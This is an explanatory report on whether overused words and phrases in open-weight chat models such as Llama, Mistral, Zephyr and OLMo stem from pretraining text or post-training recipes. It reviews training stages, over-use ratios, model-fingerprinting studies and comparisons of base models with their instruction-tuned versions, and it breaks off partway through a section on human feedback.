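# Do stock phrases in open-weight language models come from the training recipe or the base model?

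## The models, how they are trained, and what counts as a stock phrase

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine those predictions. An open-weight model is one whose developers publish the weights so that others can download and run it. Well-known examples are Llama (from Meta), Mistral (from Mistral AI), Zephyr (from Hugging Face) and OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI). Chat assistants from all of these overuse many of the same words, names and sentence openings. In this report, a stock phrase is a word, name, phrase or sentence pattern that appears far more often in a model's writing than in a stated comparison text.

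In 2023 Hugging Face turned Mistral 7B into the chat assistant Zephyr-7B. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version that tended to open its answers with stock phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The researchers attributed the habit to the training examples, which were conversations written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, and filtered out such replies.

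The explanation is probably right for this phrase, because the base model, Mistral 7B, was the same before and after the filtering. But the team reported no count of the phrase at either point, and the filters also cut the data from 1.47 million conversations to about 200,000, so much else changed too. Most stock phrases are harder to trace. Only an assistant has much reason to disclaim personal experience, but flowery nouns and favorite names for heroines also appear in novels and on web pages. A model could have learned these from the general text of its early training, from the example answers that taught it to be an assistant, or from the preferences of whoever graded its answers.

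### From architecture to assistant

Every model begins as an architecture, the design of the network. It sets the number of layers, how attention works (the mechanism that lets the network use earlier words to predict the next one) and how normalization keeps the internal numbers in a workable range. The architecture contains no language, and the weights are random before training, so an untrained model outputs noise.

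Llama, Mistral and OLMo are all decoder-only Transformers, which process text from left to right and predict each token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens before it. Their designs differ only slightly. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, describes the Llama 3 models as Transformers with slight modifications for efficiency, such as a form of attention that needs less memory. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) lists a few departures from Llama, chiefly a sliding window that limits attention in each layer to the last 4,096 tokens. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with Llama's activation function and its way of encoding word positions, but a simpler kind of normalization. All of these changes were made for speed, memory or stable training rather than to change wording, though only tests on base models can show whether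 they affect it anyway.

Pretraining makes an untrained network able to write. The developers feed the network an enormous amount of text, called the pretraining mixture, and adjust the weights so that each actual next token becomes a little more probable. OLMo's mixture was Dolma, an open collection of about 2.7 trillion tokens. About 82 percent of Dolma is web pages, 13 percent is code, and 0.2 percent is books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old, out-of-copyright works. Meta and Mistral AI have released no such collection for their models.

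A pretraining mixture is also not a neutral sample of human writing. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, set the proportions of their mixture by training many tiny models on different mixtures and checking which models best predicted the right answers to test questions. The chosen mixture leans heavily toward science and software. Within each topic, they repeated the pages that a quality filter ranked highest, up to seven times, and dropped the lowest-ranked ones. Any phrase that is especially common in highly ranked pages would therefore become more common in the pretraining data, before any assistant training.

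Midtraining is a late part of pretraining on a smaller, selected mixture. It matters here because it blurs the line between the base model and what comes after. Olmo 3's midtraining mixture holds 100 billion tokens, and the sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic account for about 57.5 percent of it. Not all of that is the work of a language model, but much of it is:

- GPT-4o mini rewrote Reddit threads as multiple-choice questions (5.9 percent of the mixture).
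- Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rewrote web pages about mathematics (5.6 percent for the largest such set).
- An older Qwen model wrote questions and answers about Wikipedia passages (3 percent).

A further 1.1 percent is example conversations from Tülu 3, a dataset made for training assistants. The team removed the special markers that normally separate user and assistant turns and joined the messages with blank lines, so the conversations are formatted like ordinary text.

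These stages, plus a short extra one on long documents for Olmo 3, produce the base model. A base model continues text, so when given a question it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing a page of homework.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. The model usually learns from example answers first and then from preferences between answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute's account of an openly published recipe, traces this order to OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022). The training recipe consists of the data, the methods and the order of the steps.

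Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, uses the same next-token prediction as before, but on a set of prompts with good example replies. People can write the replies, but a stronger model, called a teacher, often does it more cheaply. Zephyr's SFT data came entirely from a teacher. Since the model learns to reproduce the replies token by token, it learns the phrases the teacher uses often as well as the facts in its replies.

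Preference data, by contrast, consists of pairs of answers to one prompt, with one marked as better. Developers can make it without human judges, as they did for UltraFeedback, the preference set used to train Zephyr. According to Tunstall and colleagues, each of its 64,000 prompts went to four different models, and GPT-4 scored the four answers on qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and following the instructions. For Zephyr, they took the answer with the highest average score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. *UltraFeedback* (2023) instead uses the scores to train a separate reward model, which learns to grade answers.

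Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does not use that reward model. Training starts from the SFT model and keeps a frozen copy of it for reference. For each pair of answers, DPO compares the probability the model gives each answer with the probability the frozen copy gives it, then adjusts the weights so that the chosen answer's probability rises relative to the rejected one's. DPO needs a competent starting model. When the Zephyr team applied it to Mistral 7B without SFT, the resulting model scored 4.76 out of 10 on a standard chat test, against 7.00 with both steps, and had trouble even with the format of a conversation.

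DPO trains a model on the differences between the two answers, including unintended ones. Length is the clearest example. Ettinger and colleagues found that chosen answers were often much longer than rejected ones; in a fifth of the pairs judged by a GPT model, the gap was at least 538 tokens. Models trained on such pairs became wordier, so the team capped the gap at 100 tokens for chat data. Models could presumably pick up a stock phrase in the same way if it is more common in the chosen answers. This is an argument by analogy, and it doesn't establish how much DPO would amplify the phrase.

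The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model produces several answers to a prompt, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics, the program compares the result with a reference answer, and for code it runs tests. These checks don't measure style, so they should put little direct pressure on phrasing. However, Olmo 3's last stage also includes general chat, where no program can check the answer. There, a Qwen3 model gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, so the reward again depends on a judge's preferences.

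Names can also be overrepresented in the data at this stage. In a draft set of 57,819 chat examples for Olmo 3, "Natsuki" appeared 1,284 times and "Monika" 1,243 times because users role-play with characters from a video game. Ettinger and colleagues capped each such character at ten mentions.

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. If a developer publishes a checkpoint after each stage, as the Allen Institute does, others can look for the stage at which a phrase becomes common.

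### What "base" can mean

The claim that a phrase "comes from the base" is ambiguous. "Base" can mean the network design, the pretraining text or the resulting weights, and evidence about one is often not evidence about the others.

If the network design caused stock phrases, different designs would develop different phrases from the same text, whereas if the pretraining text caused them, identical networks would develop different phrases from different collections. A model's weights depend on both the design and the text, as well as on the length of training, the order of the documents and the random seed. They also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the first OLMo about 50,000, so one model may produce in a single step a word that the other builds from several tokens.

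One small piece of evidence suggests that chance differences between training runs matter little. Groeneveld and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter design on the same text on two computing clusters, with chips from two manufacturers, and got nearly identical test scores. But scores on multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to whether two models overuse the same adjective.

Replacing Mistral 7B with OLMo-7B under a fixed recipe changes the design, the pretraining text and the weights together. If the rate of a phrase then changes, the base model matters, but the experiment doesn't show which part of it is responsible. The text is the more likely cause because the designs are so similar. Confirming this would require pretraining a model from scratch, changing either the text or the design while keeping the other fixed, and few groups can afford that.

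In recent models, a phrase that the finished assistant shares with its base model may still have come from data written for assistants. Olmo 3's base model, for example, was trained on the Tülu 3 conversations during midtraining.

### Recipes on record

Developers differ widely in how much they disclose, and according to *Tulu 3*, most successful assistants come with limited information about their data, code or recipes. The table lists seven assistants released between 2023 and 2025. "Not public" means the developer has not released the data; "not named" means the model's paper does not identify it. Teachers include models that wrote or graded answers.

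| Assistant | Base model | SFT data | Preference data | Teacher models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.x Instruct | Llama 3.x | Not public | Not public (method: DPO) | Not public | *LLMs4All* |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Mistral 7B | Public datasets, not named | None reported | Not named | Jiang and colleagues |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | Mistral 7B | UltraChat, about 200,000 conversations | UltraFeedback | GPT-3.5-turbo (writer), GPT-4 (grader) | Tunstall and colleagues |
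| OLMo-7B Instruct | OLMo-7B | Earlier Tülu mixture, part human-written | UltraFeedback | Various writers, GPT-4 (grader) | Groeneveld and colleagues |
| Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 | Tülu 3 mixture | Answers from a pool of models | Pool of writers, GPT-4o (grader) | *Tulu 3*, Ettinger and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | OLMo 2 | Tülu 3 mixture, adapted | Answers from a pool of models | Pool of writers, GPT-4o (grader) | *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Ettinger and colleagues |
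| Olmo 3 Instruct | Olmo 3 | Dolci Instruct SFT, 2.15 million prompts | Dolci Instruct DPO, 260,000 prompts | GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and others (writers), GPT-4.1 (grader) | Ettinger and colleagues |

Some of these models share a base model but differ in post-training. Zephyr and Mistral 7B Instruct both started from the weights of Mistral 7B, so Zephyr is a Mistral model with different post-training rather than a separate family. Tülu 3 and Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct both started from Llama 3.1. If two models with the same base differ in their phrases, post-training must be the reason. Phrases they share could come from the base model or from overlapping post-training data. Overlap is hard to rule out for the Mistral pair, because Jiang and colleagues say only that they used instruction datasets publicly available on Hugging Face.

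Other models have different bases but share post-training data or methods. Groeneveld and colleagues trained OLMo-7B Instruct with an earlier Tülu set-up, which took its preference data from UltraFeedback, the collection also used for Zephyr. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, study Tülu 3 built on Llama 3.1 alongside several OLMo models, with checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the OLMo 2 assistants follow the practices of Tülu 3, with a preference for permissively licensed data. So Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 have each gone through much the same post-training.

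These pairs cover three of the four cases in an experiment with two base models and two recipes: Llama 3.1 with Meta's recipe, Llama 3.1 with Tülu 3's, and OLMo 2 with roughly Tülu 3's. Nobody outside Meta can run the fourth, OLMo 2 with Meta's recipe, because the recipe's data isn't public.

The teachers listed in the table matter as much as the datasets. An OpenAI model wrote or graded data for every assistant in the table whose teachers are on record, so two developers who never shared data could still end up with the same phrases through GPT-4. Olmo 3 is a partial exception. Many of its preference pairs set an answer from Qwen3 32B against one from Qwen3 0.6B, on the principle that the larger model's answer will usually be better. Training on these pairs would favor phrases that the larger Qwen uses more than the smaller one, even though Olmo 3 is an American model built on other weights.

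Two recipes can use the same dataset but share only its prompts. Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data includes 22,303 prompts from UltraFeedback, but the answers are new. Most of the phrasing is in the answers, so by that measure Olmo 3 has less in common with Zephyr than the shared dataset name suggests. Post-training also does not always start from the base model. Olmo 3 Instruct began from a checkpoint that had already learned to write out long chains of reasoning from text largely generated by Qwen's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

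### Measuring over-use

Complaints about machine prose usually call it "slop", which is a broader category than stock phrases. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) divides slop into several faults. The closest to stock phrases is "templatedness", which covers repeated standard transitions as well as layout problems such as too many bullet points. Templatedness has to be judged by a reader, whereas stock phrases can be identified by counting them and comparing the counts with a reference.

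The over-use ratio is the rate of a phrase in a model's output divided by its rate in the comparison text:

over-use ratio = (uses in model output ÷ words of model output) ÷ (uses in comparison text ÷ words of comparison text)

This hypothetical example uses invented counts of the phrase "a testament to". An assistant, the base model it was trained from, and a group of people all respond to the same set of prompts.

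| Text | Words | Uses of the phrase | Uses per million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's answers | 500,000 | 60 | 120 |
| Base model's output | 500,000 | 12 | 24 |
| Human answers | 2,000,000 | 8 | 4 |

The assistant's ratio is 120 ÷ 4, or 30, against human writing, and 120 ÷ 24, or 5, against the base model's output. The first ratio measures how much more often the assistant uses the phrase than people do, and the second measures how much post-training raised its use. Quoting the 30 as the effect of post-training wrongly includes the base model's own habit, which in this example is already 6 times the human rate (24 ÷ 4).

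The base model accounts for a factor of 6 and post-training for a factor of 5, which together make a 30-fold increase. Even with perfect data, the share that comes from post-training depends on the scale used. Post-training contributed 96 of the 116 extra occurrences per million words, or 83 percent, but slightly less than half of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Any study that reports a percentage has used one of these scales, whether or not it states which.

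The ratio is also unreliable for rare phrases. The human rate above is based on eight occurrences, and if there had been four, the ratio would have been 60 instead of 30. With none, it would be undefined, so researchers often add a small constant to the counts or set a minimum. The ratio can also mislead when a single answer repeats the phrase twenty times. Counting the share of answers that contain the phrase avoids this.

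The ratio also depends on the comparison text. If researchers compare a model's short stories with human news reports, part of the ratio will measure the gap between news and fiction. Base models don't answer prompts reliably, so an experimenter has to format the prompt to elicit an answer, for instance as a web page with a question and the start of a reply, and that format may itself make certain phrases more likely. In a model like Olmo 3, whose midtraining included assistant conversations, the base rate may already include some of the effect of assistant-style data, in which case the ratio of assistant to base would understate that effect.

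### Why phrases are shared, and why families differ

Suppose an assistant from another family, built on another base model, uses "a testament to" 60 times per million words. Its ratio against human writing is 15, compared with 30 for the first assistant. The overuse they share and the twofold difference between them may well have separate causes.

Models may share phrases because of similar web text in their pretraining mixtures, the same few teachers and graders, or any tendency of preference training to exaggerate a common choice. Differences between families must come from something that varies between them, such as the particular pretraining mixture, the SFT data or a filter like the one the Zephyr team applied. For example, GPT-4's preferences might make the phrase more common in both assistants, while the gap between 60 and 120 comes from their base models. It is just as conceivable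 that the web supplied the phrase to every model and the recipes determine how often each assistant repeats it.

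## Comparisons of finished models: shared phrases and family differences

Researchers can compare finished assistants by giving them the same prompts, without knowing anything about their training. These studies cover far more models than any other evidence on stock phrases. They show a good deal of shared wording, but also differences between families that are consistent enough to identify the base models of many assistants.

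### Counting overused phrases

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, profiled models in order to strip the repetitive phrases out of them. A profile takes five steps:

1. The model writes stories for prompts collected from Reddit, 2,000 of them in the main experiments.
2. A program counts each word and each run of two or three words, ignoring stop words such as "a" and "above". "Voice barely above a whisper" therefore counts as "voice barely whisper".
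3. The program divides each rate by the rate in human text, which gives the over-use ratio. For single words the human rates come from wordfreq, a library of general word frequencies. For longer runs they come from Reddit fiction and Project Gutenberg books.
4. Any pattern that turns up under fewer than three prompts drops out, so that one story's heroine cannot dominate the list.
5. The 120 words, 40 two-word runs and 40 three-word runs with the highest ratios make up the profile.

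In stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" appeared at 85,513 times its human rate and "shimmered" at 2,882 times. The three-word sequence "heart hammered ribs" appeared at 1,192 times its human rate and "voice trembling slightly" at 731 times. Paech and colleagues found similar ratios in Mistral Small 3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. Across 96 prompts, Mistral Small 3.1 wrote "eyes never leaving" a total of 102 times.

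The figure for Elara is inflated because wordfreq measures general English, where storybook names rarely appear. The ratios for three-word sequences are more reliable because the human text used for comparison is also mostly fiction, although many of the Gutenberg novels are too old to contain modern clichés.

The researchers then compared the profiles of 67 models. The table shows some of the most widespread patterns and the share of models that have each one on their list.

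| Word | Share of models | Three-word run | Share of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| flickered | 98.5% | voice barely whisper | 68.7% |
| leaned | 82.1% | said voice low | 61.2% |
| gaze | 80.6% | air thick scent | 49.3% |
| containment | 77.6% | took deep breath | 44.8% |
| whispered | 68.7% | smile playing lips | 43.3% |

"Flickered" appears on all but one of the 67 lists, so its overuse can't be limited to a single family. But the overlap in single words is partly an artifact. Characters lean, gaze and whisper in human novels too, and comparison with a general word list makes all fiction look heavy on such verbs. The lists also include "containment" and "addendum" (74.6 percent of lists), which are less typical of fiction and probably come from prompts that ask for a story in the form of a case file.

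Three-word runs are less exposed to this problem, and they overlap less across models. Only two appear on more than half of the lists, and the twentieth most widely shared appears on 19.4 percent. Adding up the shares of those twenty shows that an average model has about seven of them among its 40 three-word runs. The other 33 are phrases that at most a fifth of the models share, so most of a model's list lies outside the shared core. When Paech and colleagues grouped the models by how differently they rank their overused patterns, the profiles clustered within families and differed between them.

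They also showed that a little extra training can remove most of the phrases. They trained Gemma to prefer other words at the places where it had begun a banned phrase, adjusting only the last five layers and the output layer. Banned patterns became 83 to 92 percent rarer, with almost no loss in writing quality. In Llama 3.3 70B, where they adjusted only the output layer, the reduction was 66 percent. So post-training can strongly affect how often a phrase appears. That doesn't mean post-training introduced the phrase, since the same procedure would presumably work on a cliché the model had learned from web fiction.

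### Similar answers from different developers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked beyond fiction. They picked 100 open-ended queries from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. They compared the answers with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts get a similarity score of 1.

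The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from China, scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some of the wording was identical. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

The GPT models and the Qwen models behind Alibaba's paid service tended to resemble even models from other families. Jiang, Chai and colleagues suggest that shared data pipelines or synthetic training text may be the reason, but they could not check because the developers keep their training data private. Their suggestion fits the published training recipes, which often use GPT and Qwen models as teachers. But a model trained on an unusually broad sample of the web might also resemble other models.

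In their critique *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined the original answers of 43 open-weight models to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time." Of the 2,150 answers, 90.2 percent compared time to a river and 4.5 percent compared it to a thief, the next most common image.

The same critique makes the similarity scores look much less dramatic. A score of 0.71 is far above the 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts, partly because two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and a rough length even without copying. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Those pairs had a median score of 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range reported between models. The revised *Artificial Hivemind* describes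 the comparison with random pairs as a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline.

Even after this correction, pairs of answers in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. However, that figure comes from comparing each model's answers with one another, so it measures how much a model repeats itself, not how much models from different developers agree.

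Neither team has a human baseline. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, and if nine people in ten also chose it, its over-use ratio would be about 1 and it wouldn't count as a stock phrase. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Using a separate set of 15 models, they found that time is one of the least varied of twelve topics, so the river example overstates how much models agree in general.

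### Fingerprints of lineage

Model families differ enough in their behavior that several methods can tell them apart, and these methods often identify the base model even after other developers have retrained it.

The largest comparison involves no writing by the models. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, computed how probable each of 1,018 models makes the same 10,000 short texts. The logarithms of these probabilities give each model a list of 10,000 numbers. The researchers subtracted each model's average and then each text's average, which leaves a list, q, showing where a model's predictions are unusual. The distance between two such lists approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

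2 × KL(model i, model j) ≈ ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² ÷ N

Here N is the number of texts. Dividing the divergence by the length of the texts gives the extra bits per byte needed to encode one model's text with the other model's predictions.

On the resulting map, models of the same type tend to be close together. Nine of the ten nearest neighbors of Meta's Llama 3 8B base model have Llama 3 in their names, although different groups tuned them for different purposes, such as medicine and Italian chat. In a tree of the 100 most-downloaded models, Zephyr-7B-beta is among other derivatives of Mistral 7B. But Meta's chat versions of Llama 2 are in a different part of the tree from the Llama 2 base models, so post-training can place a model far from its base.

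The choice of texts favors the base model. They come from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, scientific papers, code and other documents, which is the kind of material a model learns to predict in pretraining. Oyama and colleagues note that other texts would produce a different map. A map made from assistants' answers might give post-training more weight.

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared a smaller part of the predictions, the 20 most likely next tokens. It gave 32 open-weight models 250 unfinished prompts, such as "The capital of France is". The score for a pair of models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 scored 0.76 at 7 billion parameters and 0.81 at 32 billion. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored only 0.20.

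*TokenPrint* also provides rare evidence on whether such resemblance comes from the training text or the architecture. It compares Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the Pile, with a version of RWKV, a recurrent model, trained on the same text. After a correction for tokens that match by chance, Pythia and RWKV models had a similarity score of 0.43, the same as Pythia models of different sizes had with one another, while unrelated models scored 0.15. This supports the view that pretraining text matters more than network design, but most of the prompts test facts, and factual answers are weak evidence about stylistic choices such as adjectives.

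Two other fingerprints use only the text that models produce. For *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the researchers put 600 benchmark questions to 305 models, converted every answer into an embedding and compressed each model's embeddings into one short list of numbers. A classifier using these lists could tell documented relatives from random pairs of models with an area under the curve of up to 0.992 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The test was fairly easy, since two random models usually have little in common. A more telling result is that Qwen models retrained on DeepSeek's answers still had lists similar to those of other Qwen models.

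The smallest fingerprint uses one-word answers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for things like a random number, a color or a city, in four languages and usually 30 times each. Models have different biases when asked for random answers. Asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Llama 3.3 answered 53 most often. For 59.5 percent of the models, the model with the most similar answers belonged to the same documented family, compared with 18.4 percent expected by chance. The method identified 81 percent of Mistral models but only 58 percent of Llama models.

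Two of the exceptions and near-exceptions are useful here because the assistant and its base model came from different developers. Cogito v2.1, trained from a DeepSeek V3 base, landed nearest to three DeepSeek models. Nvidia's Nemotron Super 49B, a derivative of Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. Bruckner concludes that heavy post-training can overwrite the traces of lineage. Favorite numbers are also more like stock phrases than the probabilities models assign to pages of the Pile are, because a favorite number and a stock phrase are both choices a model keeps making where many others would do.

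### Writing without a question

Family differences are easy to see when the prompt has almost no content. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) prompted 16 open-weight models with openings such as "Actually," or a bare punctuation mark. They left out the chat template, the markers that separate a user's turns from the assistant's, and collected 16,000 continuations from each model.

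GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, wrote about programming in 27.1 percent of its texts and mathematics in 24.6 percent. Llama wrote more about literature (9.1 percent), DeepSeek wrote about religion more often than the others, and Qwen produced many multiple-choice exam questions.

Some continuations got stuck repeating themselves. Kwon and Zou counted a text as degenerate if a string of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and filled at least 5 percent of the output. This happened in 1.9 percent of DeepSeek's texts and 10.3 percent of Qwen's, and the repeated material differed too. The researchers searched it for four polite expressions, "feel free to", "thank", "best regards" and "let me know":

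| Family | Degenerate texts with a polite expression |
|---|---|
| Qwen | 27.8% |
| GPT-OSS | 26.9% |
| Llama | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek | 0.6% |

Two thirds of the Qwen texts with these expressions also contained emojis, and none of the GPT-OSS texts did. Some of Llama's loops were invitations to follow someone on Facebook and Instagram.

The study doesn't show where these leftover phrases come from, because all four families had already been through post-training. "Let me know" may well come from assistant training and the social-media links from web pages, but "best regards" could come from either, since people also end emails with it. The study also includes no Mistral, Zephyr or OLMo models.

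When the researchers put the chat template back and gave the models an opening like "Let's think step by step", the models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted. The same weights that produce fiction or exam questions without the template can produce much the same helpful reply with it.

### How both findings can be true

The shared phrases and the family fingerprints need not conflict, because they measure different things. This is an inference that none of these studies tests directly. A probability fingerprint averages over everything a model might write next, nearly all of which is unrelated to stock phrases. A list of overused phrases includes only the few patterns with the highest ratios.

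Some invented numbers show how large the gap can be. Suppose that at one point in every 1,000 tokens a base model would use a certain phrase with probability 0.05, and post-training raises this to 0.5. Readers would see the phrase ten times as often. The KL divergence at that point is

0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.05) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 1.2 bits

Spread over 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0012 bits per token, or about 0.0003 bits per byte if a token averages four bytes. On the map by Oyama and colleagues, the closest neighbor of Llama 3 8B that isn't practically a copy is 0.0104 bits per byte away, about 35 times that distance. A phrase could therefore become ten times as frequent, which any reader would notice, and hardly move the model on the map. Post-training might give every family the same few dozen phrases and still leave each assistant close to its own base model.

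The calculation removes the apparent contradiction, but it would be the same if the phrase had come from the base model, so it does not favor either side. The *Antislop* profiles contain only visible words and also cluster by family, so phrases and fingerprints do not divide neatly into shared and distinctive features.

### What a family name combines

All these comparisons cannot show whether a family's phrases come from its network design, its pretraining text or its training recipe, because the three usually change together from one family to another. Classifiers that identify which model wrote a text have the same limitation when each model has its own base and recipe.

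Derivatives such as Zephyr, Cogito and Nemotron partly separate the effects of the base model from those of the training recipe. Traces of the base model often, but not always, remain after training with a new recipe. However, this evidence comes from probabilities and random choices, not over-use ratios. The stock-phrase profiles in *Antislop* would cluster by family whether the cause was the pretraining text, the example answers or the developer's choice of teacher model, so clustering alone would not identify the cause.

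## Comparisons of a base model with its instruction-tuned version

Comparing an assistant with its own base model separates the effect of post-training from most other differences between model families. For example, Llama 3.2-3B Instruct is Llama 3.2-3B Base after Meta's post-training. The two share the same layers, tokenizer and pretraining text, so any difference in their writing comes from either the post-training or the way researchers prompted them.

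To isolate the effect of post-training, a study must compare a base model with the instruction-tuned version of that same model. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) instead compares older base models with newer instruction-tuned ones and finds less varied grammar and vocabulary in the newer group. The pretraining text also changed between those generations, so post-training is only one possible reason for the difference.

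Even comparing a base model with its own instruction-tuned version misses phrases that the base model overuses and that post-training doesn't change. To find those phrases, researchers also need to compare both models with human text.

### Words that become more common

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, with the same instruction to continue an academic article. The abstracts date from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. They then used GPT-4o to remove repetitive loops and remarks such as "Certainly, here is" from the output, which left 2.3 million words from the base version and 2.2 million from the instruction-tuned version. They counted each word by its dictionary form and part of speech.

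| Word | Base, uses per million | Instruct, uses per million | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84-fold |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 49-fold |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29-fold |

The exact size of the largest increase, for "nuanced", is unreliable because Base hardly used the word. Its rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in 2.3 million words, and two more would have cut the figure by half or more. But chance can't explain the increase itself, because Instruct used the word more than a hundred times.

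Other words near the top of the list are less convincing. "Flake" and "theanine" (a compound found in tea) both rose from 0.6 to 10.7 per million, but these increases seem to reflect the topics of the abstracts rather than a habit of style. Juzek and Ward traced a similar jump in "radar" to several abstracts about radar, where Instruct's text stayed on the subject and Base's did not. Counting the abstracts that contain a word, rather than every use of it, would have reduced this problem.

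The researchers also compared Instruct's continuations with the real second halves of the abstracts. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, it used 813 significantly more than the human authors did. So the increase did more than correct for words that Base uses too rarely.

The near-perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because both comparisons use the same Instruct counts. If the count for "radar" were high by chance, the word would seem overused relative to both Base and the human text. The list of 814 also leaves out any word that Base and Instruct overuse equally. A more informative check starts with 32 words, such as "delve" and "pivotal", that Juzek and Ward collected from earlier research on words that language models overuse. Instruct used 28 of them more than Base did.

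These figures don't measure how far Base itself departs from human writing, but Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) measured this for Llama 3 at two sizes in *Do LLMs write like humans?* They started with 12,000 human texts, including news, fiction, academic prose and film scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of a text, asked it to write 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with the author's own next 500 words. The table shows some of the most overused words and their overuse ratios.

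| Model | Overused words |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base | Deborah (52), Rambo (22), goodnight (18) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | unease (101), palpable (48), reminder (33), camaraderie (23) |
| Llama 3 70B base | bananas (31), paperback (30), Verona (25) |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | unease (63), palpable (47), camaraderie (24), reminder (24) |

The base models' words are mostly names and topics. "Deborah" appears largely because one continuation repeated the name 308 times. The Instruct models' words belong to a recognizable style, and OpenAI's GPT-4o shares some of them, with ratios of 162 for "camaraderie" and 95 for "palpable". Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, not the pretraining text, introduced the bias toward these words.

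Their lists of the ten most overused words for each model allow a rough check of that conclusion. The tenth word on the 8B base model's list has a ratio of 10. "Unease" is not on that list, so its ratio in the base model can't be much above 10, and post-training must have raised it about tenfold or more to reach 101. "Palpable" is not on the list either, and its ratio rose at least about fivefold. But the base model could still use either word eight or nine times as often as people do without the word making the list, so the lists don't rule out a contribution from the base model.

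A stock phrase is also usually longer than a single word. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) gives a better example, "a testament to the", which occurs 163 times per million words in a large collection of model-written English. It never occurs in the human texts used for comparison, but those total only about a million words, so a phrase that people use once per million words could easily be missing by chance. Among the models, the phrase appears mainly in instruction-tuned ones from several companies and is rare or absent in base models. The paper suggests that it spread through synthetic instruction data, which consists of example conversations written by other models. That would fit the published recipes, which repeatedly use the same few teacher models.

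Post-training can also make a habit rarer. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes, which many readers associate with chatbots. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 per thousand words and the Instruct version used none. Freeburg takes the base figure as a sign of a latent tendency that some developers' post-training amplifies and Meta's suppresses. But that figure comes from only four em dashes in about 8,000 words, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The base model also used em dashes less often than the human essays in the same study, which averaged 3.23 per thousand words.

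### Whether human feedback is the cause

Juzek and Ward say post-training made these words more common, and they think the main cause is learning from human feedback, their term for DPO and for older methods that also train on people's preferences. In their account, the people who compare answers slightly favor those with words like "underscore", and training amplifies this preference, so the model uses such words much more often.

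Testing this required pairs of abstracts that differed in little except their vocabulary. GPT-4o reduced 50 real abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. The researchers kept those of 90 to 110 words and threw out any that contained one of 21 notorious words, including "delve". For each of the remaining 8,710, they added up a score over all its words:

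score of a word = percentage increase from Base to Instruct ÷ 1,000

They paired the highest-scoring abstract on each subject with the lowest-scoring one. From the pairs whose abstracts were similar in length, they used the 30 with the widest score gaps. The word-heavy abstracts scored 7.2 on average and the others 1.7.

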